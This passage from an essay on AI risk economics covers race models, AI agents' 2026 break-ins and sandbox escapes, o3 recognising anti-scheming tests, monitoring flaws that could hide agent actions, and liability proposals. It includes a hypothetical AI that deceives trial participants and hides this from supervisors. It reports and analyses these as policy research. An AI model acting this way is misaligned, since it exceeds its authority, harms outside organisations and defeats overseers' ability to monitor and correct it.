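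These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model has one race with one winner, no customers or governments, and a direct trade-off between safety and speed. In the model, if skill matters enough compared with cutting corners, the risk disappears even among bitter rivals. Still, the model shows that fear of dying may not be enough to make competitors careful. Armstrong and colleagues note that the model applies to any technology where being first brings a large advantage.

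### How much risk would everyone else accept?

A company that takes some risk of extinction may still be serving the public interest, because AI could also make people much richer and healthier. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk a planner who counted everybody's welfare would accept. In his first example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year people use it. He calls this risk "completely made up" and uses it only to illustrate the trade-off.

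How long the planner would use AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's welfare, the planner would use AI for 40 years. People would become 55 times as rich, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra income falls faster, as economists often assume, the planner would stop after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the planner wouldn't use AI at all under either assumption.

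Longer lives matter more than higher incomes in Jones's calculations. If the value of extra income falls at the faster rate as people get richer, the planner would accept a one-time extinction risk of only about 2% to 5% in return for rapid growth. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to between 25% and 30%. This further weakens the self-preservation argument, because a manager who expects AI to add decades to his life might accept a risk of extinction for selfish reasons. But Jones's model implies that rich people should be less willing than poor people to risk their lives for more income, and the people who run AI companies are mostly very rich.

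The planner weighs gains against losses for everyone. In the worked example, the company bears about 1/73,000 of the loss from extinction, while its owners could receive a far larger share of the profits from AI. The company would therefore accept much more risk than the planner in many cases, even if both agreed on the facts.

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will build AI and estimates how much society should spend to make it less dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's economic output per person. After adjusting for how well the spending might work, and without counting future generations, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year, roughly $290 billion in the United States, would usually be justified. The main exceptions are cases where the risk is low and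 spending does little to reduce it.

The weakest part of the estimate is how effective the spending would be, because nobody knows how much a billion dollars of safety research would reduce the risk. Jones's central case assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the risk that money can remove. If safety research is much less effective than that, the case for spending so much is weaker.

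Still, the company in the worked example would pay at most $5.5 billion, once, to halve a 1% risk. Americans might together be willing to pay far more, but Bostrom expects markets to undersupply this kind of shared protection. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending to prevent AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear wars, even without giving special weight to people in the distant future.

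## Do accidents and investors give AI companies enough warning?

If nobody can learn from the worst accident, companies have to learn from smaller ones. Investors might also warn companies by paying less for shares in those that seem dangerous. Events in 2026 provide evidence about both. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into outside organisations' computers, and Anthropic sold shares to the public while telling buyers that AI could threaten humanity.

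### When does a small accident warn of a large one?

A small accident helps people prevent a large one if both have the same cause, somebody detects and reports the small one, and there is time to respond. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information about a discount, the airline learned that chatbots make things up, but the error didn't show whether an AI agent might break into a power station.

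Even a warning that meets all these conditions can go to waste, as the first 737 MAX crash did.

Small accidents also reveal more about how often things go wrong than about how bad the worst case is. California alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). None of these escapes caused a catastrophe, but even if each had a 1-in-100 chance of causing one, there would be a 45% chance that 80 escapes would pass without one. OpenAI's engineers could therefore learn a lot about how agents get out and still have little idea how much harm the next escape might do.

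### What did AI agents do in 2026?

On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read some internal files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patients' records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, the team emailed the responsible agency's inbox for tip-offs from the public. The agency noticed the email the next day.

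In July, AI agents taking one of OpenAI's tests of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

Other developers then found similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations since April during tests it had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported in July. Google also reported unauthorised access during a security test, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. ETV Bharat reported in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. By late October, OpenAI had told more than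 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

These incidents plausibly share a cause with much worse ones. In both the Medicare and the Hugging Face cases, agents used unauthorised methods while working on assigned tasks. A more capable agent that did the same could do far more damage.

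Detection and disclosure went badly at first. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between somebody finding a software flaw and somebody exploiting it had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours (HeadTopics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). A warning that takes 83 days is of little use against an attacker that fast. OpenAI has since improved. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, which he said had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another break-in within 48 hours (TVN24, *OpenAI przeprasza*).

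### Could a model hide its defects during tests?

Developers would rather learn from tests than from accidents, but this works only if a model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them, and a model might similarly detect a test and behave better during it.

Bronson Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from its user. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), they report that the share of tests in which the model took such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. It took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware of being tested, and more when they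 made it less aware.

Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the tests. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time in the remaining tests and in real use. Its developer would measure a failure rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the rate in real use.

One reply is that developers can make tests harder to recognise, and a model that can't tell a test from real use has to behave well in both. Another is that developers can monitor models in real use and keep records. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching old records, whereas an asbestos manufacturer could not have checked its former workers' lungs this way. The Hugging Face agents attacked an outside company while their test was still running, so theirs was not a case of behaving well in a test and badly afterwards.

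These are good replies, but records help only if they include the agents' actions. METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Known incidents are also a biased sample, because they include only those that agents failed to hide or didn't try to hide.

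### Do new models make old evidence useless?

The other worry specific to AI is that the product changes before anyone learns from its failures. OpenAI had already begun releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, when it emailed the Australian agency in September. According to Mint, Anthropic told investors that its models might develop so quickly that it could not adequately evaluate or safeguard them.

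Some evidence goes out of date faster than other evidence, and evidence that a barrier can contain AI agents can do so quickly. In September, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws. A barrier that held last year's agents might not hold these, so a year without escapes would be weak evidence of safety.

Evidence of how agents tend to behave seems to stay relevant for longer. OpenAI's agents were still escaping in September, three months after the Medicare break-in, although the company had changed its models and safeguards since then. Anthropic also warned that AI systems that help build their successors might pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News. Inherited flaws would be bad for safety, but they would make the record of older models more relevant to newer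 ones.

Developers also have an advantage over most manufacturers because they can repeat every old test on a new model before releasing it. OpenAI caught a problem this way. It cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model did not meet its safety standards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). Repeating old tests works best for failures that somebody has already thought of and can trigger easily. It is much less useful for very rare failures or those that only a more capable model could cause.

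### Did customers and investors punish OpenAI?

If customers had left OpenAI over the break-ins, its sales should have suffered. Reports of those sales conflict, partly because they use annualised revenue, which companies project from a shorter period and calculate in different ways. The table reconciles the figures using Dina's (2026) account in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*.

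| Figure | What it appears to be |
|---|---|
| Over $40 billion | Annualised revenue in mid-August, including some sales through Microsoft from which OpenAI no longer received money |
| Nearly $70 billion | An investor's estimate for September |
| About $50 billion | OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of September |
| $70 billion or more | OpenAI's forecast for the end of December |

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported the September estimate of nearly $70 billion. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said that annualised revenue grew by 70% between the end of June and the end of September. Somebody seems to have applied that growth to the August figure of $40 billion, which gives $68 billion. But the growth was from June's revenue, which must have been about $29 billion if the September figure of $50 billion is right. Accounts differ over whether OpenAI encouraged the mistake.

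Even on the lower figure, OpenAI's sales grew very fast during the three months that included the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may still have lost customers over the attack. It released GPT-6 Astra in the same period and told investors that growth had then accelerated, according to The Paypers (2026), so sales might have grown even faster without the break-ins. But there is no sign of a collapse like Tylenol's, and the theory predicts none when the victims are outsiders.

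Private investors did not obviously punish OpenAI either. It was seeking new money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. But it did put off selling shares to the public, and Altman said in September that this would be an "ill-advised moment to go public" because of safety concerns. The delay is a real setback, although OpenAI could still raise tens of billions of dollars privately.

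OpenAI has no public share price, so nobody can do an event study of the attack. Shares in Nvidia and other companies that depend on AI spending fell on the day investors learned that OpenAI's revenue was $50 billion rather than $70 billion. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors clearly cared about the sales figures.

### What made OpenAI change course?

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. It paused again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was probably more expensive. Customers, courts, governments and OpenAI's own rules could each have contributed to these decisions.

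The lawsuits over the break-ins came later. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued on 29 September under California's laws on hacking and unfair competition. Florida's attorney general then asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models "without third-party approved safety guardrails", according to The National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026).

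California sued OpenAI in November, arguing that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). California also accused OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by withholding details of other incidents. If that is true, legal pressure had not yet made the company open about its accidents.

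Hugging Face, the victim, is not a party to LASST's suit, so LASST has to rely on its own staff time spent dealing with the incident. Hugging Face may have had commercial reasons not to sue, because Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers, was buying it.

Optimists can argue that feedback worked, because the failures came early and did little damage. OpenAI stopped training, cancelled a release and began reporting break-ins within days instead of months. It did this while trailing Anthropic commercially, when a company has most reason to cut corners. Other developers learned from the attack too. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records for similar break-ins at Australian government websites and found none, and it suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

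Pessimists can answer that the pressure did not come from markets. Customers bought more, investors offered a higher valuation, and OpenAI had already paused and cancelled the release when LASST sued. In Australia the pressure came from politicians. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. Kwon apologised to the committee and supported mandatory incident reporting.

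The Australian government also plans a regulator that could impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). So far these penalties are mostly a threat. The government believes the Medicare agent broke no existing law, and OpenAI will probably face no penalty. The recommendations the government accepted call for officials to consider a reporting duty but do not create one, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

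The order of events doesn't rule out pressure from markets or courts, because a company can act early out of fear of losing customers or being sued. OpenAI also now cites its slower development and the cancelled release in its defense against LASST, so these decisions have some legal value to it. But that fear didn't make OpenAI secure its tests before July, as it was supposed to.

The immediate cause of the corrections seems to have been OpenAI's own safety rules, since its staff decided that a model had failed to meet them. Outsiders can't tell how far the company followed those rules out of conscience, and how far because of pressure from officials, lawyers or business customers. California's lawsuit might produce the internal documents that would settle this. It would also help to see what the company does when following the rules means stopping for a year instead of 11 days.

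### How did investors respond to Anthropic's warnings?

In its October prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it might not be able to insure itself, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that AI models might resist being switched off. It also warned that a serious accident at any leading AI company could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to much stricter regulation. Anthropic therefore has some reason to care about its rivals' safety, as the owners of nuclear reactors do.

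Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available in Anthropic's initial public offering, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. On 19 November, the first day of trading, the shares closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, although the wider market fell. That valued the company at about $1.27 trillion, or $1.75 trillion including stock options and restricted shares held by employees.

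The doubts investors expressed were mostly about money. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) quotes one who thought Anthropic had to become profitable soon, and mentions its commitments to buy nearly $900 billion of computing power. Prospective buyers had lowered their estimates of the company's value from as much as $2 trillion in early October to about $1.2–1.3 trillion in November. The Paypers links the drop to a briefing on the company's finances and a fall in technology shares.

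Investors didn't necessarily dismiss the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been talking about the dangers of AI for years, so the warnings contained little news, and share prices mostly move on news. Investors also know that companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told *Wired* in December 2025 that the market would reward safe AI because no customer asks for a less safe product. Anthropic's share sale is consistent with that, since the company presents itself to businesses as the careful developer. But its quarterly revenue had risen from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, much of it from customers who use its models to write code, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Investors would have paid a lot for that growth whatever they thought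 of the company's safety work. Customers also mostly take a safe product to mean one that doesn't harm them.

Anthropic does not seem to rely entirely on the market. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that the company asked investors not to see their shares in "purely transactional terms", and that Dario Amodei promised on the first day of trading not to bend to "either business or political pressure". There would be less business pressure to resist if the market always rewarded safety.

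### Why might share prices leave out extinction?

Even investors who believed everything in the prospectus might have paid the same price. Suppose that in ten years a share will be worth $200 and a government bond $100 if humanity survives, and both will be worth nothing if it doesn't. With no risk of extinction, the share is worth two bonds. A 10% risk lowers their expected values to $180 and $90, so the share is still worth two bonds.

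Someone choosing between two investments can ignore the risk of extinction, because both pay out only if people survive. This is true even if one is a share in the company that might cause the extinction. For example, an investor who sells Anthropic shares to buy supermarket shares is no better off if everyone dies.

Share prices can give some warning of smaller catastrophes that would leave the stock market open, at least up to the point where the company's shares become worthless. If one of Anthropic's models did $50 billion of damage, Anthropic's shareholders would lose money but a supermarket's would not, so investors have a reason to pay less for Anthropic's shares. They also have a reason to worry about accidents that would lead governments to shut the company down.

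The example also assumes that people will invest their money. Someone who expects the world to end could spend it now instead. If enough people did so, the drop in saving would affect interest rates.

### Could interest rates reveal a fear of extinction?

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish (2023) make this argument in *AGI and the EMH*. The initials stand for artificial general intelligence and the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know. People who think they may soon be dead have less reason to save. So do people who think AI will soon make them rich, because they will need the money less. In both cases lenders would demand more interest. In a standard model, the interest rate after inflation is roughly

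*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*,

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* the yearly chance of extinction, *g* the growth of consumption, and *γ* how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose *ρ* is 1%, *g* is 2% and *γ* is 1. Without any risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. A 1% yearly risk raises it to 4%. If AI instead makes consumption grow by 10% a year, the rate rises to 11%.

Long-term interest rates were low when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote, so they concluded that markets expected neither outcome within the next 30 years and that anyone who disagreed could profit by betting on higher rates. For example, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years loses about a quarter of its value if the interest rate rises from 2% to 3%, so someone who had bet against it would make a large gain.

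Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, has challenged AI pessimists to bet on their views, for instance by asking whether they have bet against the stock market. Such a bet could pay off before any catastrophe. If the danger is real and becomes more obvious, other investors should become frightened, and whoever bet early could sell at a profit.

That depends on the danger becoming obvious while there is still time to spend the money. If extinction came suddenly, the bet would never pay. A pessimist might also expect AI companies to earn enormous profits until shortly before a disaster, in which case betting against their shares could bankrupt him before he was proved right. Yudkowsky, himself a pessimist, avoided the timing problem by taking the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI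 hadn't ended the world by 2030. This amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year. Few people could borrow large sums for decades on such terms without collateral.

Cowen's challenge still has some force. A person who is sure that everyone will die within ten years but keeps paying into a pension is behaving oddly. It has less force against someone who puts the risk at 10%, since that person will probably need the pension.

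Interest rates are also a poor measure of moderate risks. A 10% chance of extinction spread over ten years would add only about one percentage point to rates. The inflation-adjusted rate on ten-year American government bonds rose by about three points between 2021 and 2023, largely because the central bank was fighting inflation. AI can also affect rates in other ways. Workers who expect to lose their jobs to it might save more, which would push rates down, while AI companies that borrow to build data centres push them up. A high rate could mean that investors expect either a boom or a disaster.

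Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for the effect more directly in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) and found that long-term American interest rates tended to fall after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. In the standard model, this means investors became less hopeful about growth, less worried about extinction, or both. But the sample contains few releases, and investors' opinions are weak evidence about a danger few of them have studied.

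Even if interest rates reflected the risk perfectly, they would give any particular company little reason to be careful. Every borrower would pay the higher rate, including a supermarket building a warehouse. A cautious AI developer would pay as much extra interest as a reckless one, and reducing the danger would barely lower its borrowing costs.

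## Can liability be redesigned to reach losses nobody could collect?

Share prices and interest rates don't penalize a reckless AI developer for the danger it creates. Courts can make it pay damages, but only up to what it owns, and only if somebody is alive to sue. Several lawyers and policy researchers want to change liability or insurance so that developers must account for larger losses. They face three problems: the company may be unable to pay (insolvency), insurers may refuse to cover the loss (uninsurability), or the loss may leave nobody to claim compensation or learn from it (finality).

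### What can victims claim now?

In the United States, someone harmed by an AI system can sue for negligence, but must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. According to barnoldlaw's *AI Liability* (2024), a 2024 primer from the research organisation RAND covers both harm done by a model itself and harm done by someone using it.

Carelessness can be hard to prove. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, compares an AI developer to a driver who hits a pedestrian. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a heavy car. Similarly, a court would probably not ask whether a developer should have released its model at all. The victim would have to name a precaution that would have prevented the injury,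 and if nobody knows how to make the model safe, no such precaution may exist.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that American courts can set a standard of care above an industry's usual practice, because they ask what was reasonable, not merely what was common. It argues that voluntary AI safety standards therefore already have some legal force. But Trout thinks courts in practice mostly compare a company with the best practice in its industry. If he is right, developers will rarely be held liable for omitting a precaution that they all omit.

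Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), suggests that victims should be able to put a case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model does something that would be a crime if a person did it, or clearly fails to be as safe as people expect. This would also help victims who can't find an expert witness because many independent specialists used to work for the leading developers and may still own shares in them.

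Weil expects product liability to be not much stricter than negligence, because the victim usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. That again requires somebody to know of a safer design. Ramakrishnan adds that product liability doesn't cover a model that escapes during a developer's internal tests, which is how the attack on Hugging Face happened.

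Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide whether a developer took reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. He thinks courts could likewise treat training and releasing unpredictable AI systems as abnormally dangerous, but doubts they will do so unprompted.

Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability because AI can benefit outsiders as well as harm them. A model that is good at hacking might help defenders more than attackers. If its developer had to pay for every attack the model aided but received nothing for the attacks it prevented, the developer might not release the model. Weil replies that governments can subsidise these benefits directly, and that letting a company ignore the harm it causes is a badly targeted subsidy.

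Misuse makes causation harder to prove. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists modified one of its open-weight models to build a bioweapon. But suppose Chinese developers learned from the same model, OpenAI rushed to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next system caused a disaster. No court would make Meta pay for that disaster, even though publishing the model contributed to it.

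Courts can also award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss, but generally only if the defendant was malicious or reckless. The Constitution limits the amount too. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court threw out a punitive award of $145 million in a case with $1 million in compensation. It said few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

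### Are legislators making liability stricter?

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, widens liability by counting software and AI systems as products. A court may presume that a product was defective if the technology makes this too hard to prove. The directive also removes member states' option to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from one defect at €70 million. But only individuals can claim, not companies, and in most countries a producer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer whose model failed in an entirely new way might well use that defence.

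The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove that an AI company's carelessness had caused harm. It formally withdrew the proposal in July 2025, according to CSIS, which expects victims to keep relying mostly on national law. The original 1985 product liability directive led to few successful claims.

Some American proposals would expand AI developers' liability, and others would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under a federal product liability law. A bill in Ohio would protect developers whose systems had passed a check by a licensed private verifier. A victim could overcome this protection only with clear and convincing evidence that the developer had committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier or hidden a danger it discovered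 later. An honest but careless developer would therefore be protected from most suits.

Connecticut has passed a milder law. From July 2027 the state may license up to five verifiers, and courts will give their findings some weight as evidence. California's Senate Bill 813, as it stood in the summer of 2026, also offered certified systems protection from liability.

CSIS recommends licensed verifiers, but Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, paid for the CSIS report. Weil compares the verifiers to the credit rating agencies that gave risky mortgage bonds good ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, because developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. CSIS answers that the state would license the verifiers and forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check. These rules should help, but a verifier could still lose customers by being strict.

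### How would Weil charge for a catastrophe that hasn't happened?

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that courts use punitive damages in cases about smaller accidents to make AI companies pay for a catastrophe in advance. Courts would then collect while the company still has money and there are still people to sue it.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough people honestly, it deceives or coerces them into joining and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so the ordinary damages are $10 million. But whoever deployed the system could not have been sure that it would limit its deception to a drug trial. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss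 of $2 billion. Each participant therefore receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

Weil would use punitive damages only for losses too large for anyone to insure, since ordinary damages can deal with the rest. He told Filan that insurance policies currently stop at around $10 billion, so he would set the threshold for uninsurable losses low at first. If a developer bought $100 billion of cover, the threshold would rise to $100 billion. The largest punitive damages would apply to accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely.

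The drug trial example leaves out one factor. The company pays only if the smaller accident happens. If releasing such a system leads to a payable accident only one time in ten, the company expects to pay $200 million on average for a risk that costs society $2 billion. To make the two equal, the punitive damages have to be

*D* = *E* / *q*,

where *E* is the expected uninsurable harm and *q* is the chance of a payable accident. Polinsky and Shavell proposed much the same adjustment for companies that often escape liability.

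The numbers are much larger for extinction. If all human lives together are worth $80 quadrillion, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction carries an expected loss of $80 billion. The table shows what a court would have to add to the ordinary damages.

| Chance that the same conduct causes a payable accident | Punitive damages |
|---|---|
| 100% | $80 billion |
| 10% | $800 billion |
| 1% | $8 trillion |

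If the same conduct were expected to cause 80 accidents that the defendant could pay for, the court would need to award only $1 billion for each. The proposal therefore works best when small accidents are common.

### Doesn't the company go bankrupt anyway?

Punitive damages of $800 billion would bring back the problem of insolvency. Suppose the chance of a payable accident is 10% and the company's owners can lose at most $400 billion. Their expected loss from the punitive damages is then $40 billion, half of the expected harm.

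That is still a large improvement over liability without punitive damages, under which a one-in-a-million chance of losing $400 billion costs the owners only $400,000 on average. Weil's proposal makes the expected penalty 100,000 times as large, because the penalty follows an accident that is 100,000 times as likely.

But the owners would gain almost nothing from making extinction less likely. If the company halved the risk of extinction, the court would award $400 billion instead of $800 billion, and the owners would lose the same amount either way. Halving the chance of the small accident, however, would save them $20 billion on average.

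Weil therefore wants to make insurance compulsory, with more cover required for more dangerous models. A developer could release a model only if it bought the cover or raised enough capital to do without it. Developers would have to start paying for the risk before any accident. Insurers would also assess the danger, and Weil expects them to be more cautious than a developer whose leaders don't believe AI could be catastrophic.

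Yet $800 billion is eighty times the largest policy Weil thinks exists. A $10 billion policy, with a 10% chance of a payable accident, covers an expected loss of $1 billion, which corresponds to an extinction risk of 1 in 80 million. If Anthropic set aside all $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments it reported for June 2026, it could cover a risk of about 1 in 6 million. It could not legally release anything riskier unless investors put up more money.

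The rule would therefore act as a ban on models that seemed too dangerous. Weil might accept this, since he says a developer facing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction should perhaps wait six months for better safety tools. But the rule could also stop a model worth releasing. A model with $200 billion of benefits and $80 billion of expected harm passes a cost-benefit test, but its developer might be unable to find $800 billion.

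The insurance requirement also conflicts with the law in California, New York and some other states, which don't let companies insure against punitive damages because a company that can pass the damages on to an insurer is barely punished. A legislature that adopted Weil's plan would have to make an exception.

### Could a jury estimate the risk of extinction?

Most juries have little idea how likely an AI system is to kill everyone, and experts disagree by far more than a factor of ten. An expert who persuaded the jury that the risk was 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in a million would raise the award from $800 billion to $8 trillion. Johnson showed how fragile such calculations are by changing two assumptions in Posner's analysis of the particle collider, which reversed its conclusion.

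Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, answers that every policy on AI risk relies on some estimate of the danger, even if nobody writes it down. A regulator has to make its estimate before the system is in use, whereas a jury makes one after the system has failed and can use the way it failed as new evidence. This is a good reply to someone who prefers regulation, although a regulator doesn't have to turn its estimate into a damages award.

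Random jury errors make a company's incentive to avoid harm too weak when the correct award is close to what the company is worth. Weil thinks juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as they are right on average, because companies respond to what they expect to pay. That would be true only if companies could pay any award. Suppose the correct award is $100 billion, and a jury is equally likely to award nothing or $200 billion. The average is correct, but a company whose owners can lose only $100 billion expects to lose $50 billion.

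The economist Robin Hanson suggested a fixed formula instead, which would multiply damages for each listed warning sign the accident displayed. Weil finds the list arbitrary and thinks juries would still need discretion, because a system can show a warning sign to varying degrees. A legislature could enact a better formula, but he doesn't think anyone knows enough to write one yet.

### Would the Constitution allow it?

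In the drug trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the ordinary damages. An award of $800 billion for the same injuries would be 80,000 times the ordinary damages. Both ratios far exceed what *State Farm* normally allows. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court also held that a jury may not punish a company for injuries to people outside the case, and nearly everyone Weil's damages are meant to protect is outside the case.

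One older decision is more helpful to Weil. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm if it had succeeded. But the company had acted in bad faith, and the possible harm was millions of dollars, not quadrillions.

Weil doesn't expect judges to adopt his proposal on their own. They would have to drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and he notes that judges didn't follow Polinsky and Shavell, who are much better known. He has more hope for legislation. Part of the constitutional objection to huge awards is that companies have no warning of them. A statute would give that warning, which might satisfy the courts on that point, but it doesn't obviously deal with *Williams*.

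### Would developers only prevent the small accidents?

A developer could try to avoid punitive damages by making small accidents rarer without making its models much safer. For instance, it might train them not to deceive people in drug trials while doing nothing about what a more capable model would do if it could escape human control. Weil accepts that this could happen and proposes reducing the punitive damages when preventing the small accident would have done little to prevent the large one. That is sensible, but the jury would have to make another difficult estimate, and the reduction would have no effect on a company that the award would bankrupt anyway.

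The company might also hide the accident. Ramakrishnan's main worry about liability is that it discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers, since whatever they find may help a plaintiff. This is particularly bad for AI because most of the people who understand the leading systems work for the companies that build them. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australian officials about the Medicare break-in even though no court was likely to make it pay billions of dollars, and Weil's proposal would give companies a much stronger reason to stay silent.

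Legislators could reduce this incentive. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for a company that fails to look for an accident or to report it. Illinois already requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. But such penalties work only if somebody eventually finds out about the accident.

### What if there is no small accident first?

Under Weil's proposal, courts collect nothing if a catastrophe happens without a smaller accident first. He concedes this and says that other policies would have to deal with such risks. He adds that the threat of punitive damages can work with few accidents, and perhaps none, because a developer that expects to pay for one will be careful enough to avoid it. But the threat won't affect a developer that believes its model will either work well or escape control completely.

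The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 offer Weil some support because they are roughly the near misses he has in mind, although many did too little damage for an ordinary lawsuit. Hugging Face has not joined the suit over the attack on it, but might have if it stood to gain billions of dollars. Weil considers sending part of the punitive damages to a fund for AI safety, which would make the reward for suing less excessive.

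An accident with one model shows only that the kind of failure that caused it comes with warnings. If a model hid its goals until it was powerful enough to succeed, or helped someone design a virus that spread before anybody noticed, there might be no earlier accident with damages small enough to pay.

### Could developers insure one another?

To address the shortage of insurance, Trout proposes requiring cover from only the few companies at the frontier, and only for specified catastrophic risks. Each company would need at least about $2 billion of cover. The policy could not exclude damage to critical infrastructure, or harm from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Developers could not insure themselves through a captive, which is an insurer they own. Insurers could meet a broader mandate with lower limits more easily, but Trout thinks they would focus on common, minor claims and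 exclude catastrophes wherever they could.

Insurers told him they might sell a few hundred million dollars of coverage at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail for coverage much above $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and threaten to make insurance companies create a joint insurer if the developers didn't. Either would be the only insurer in its market, as American Nuclear Insurers is, and a mutual could also borrow engineers from its members.

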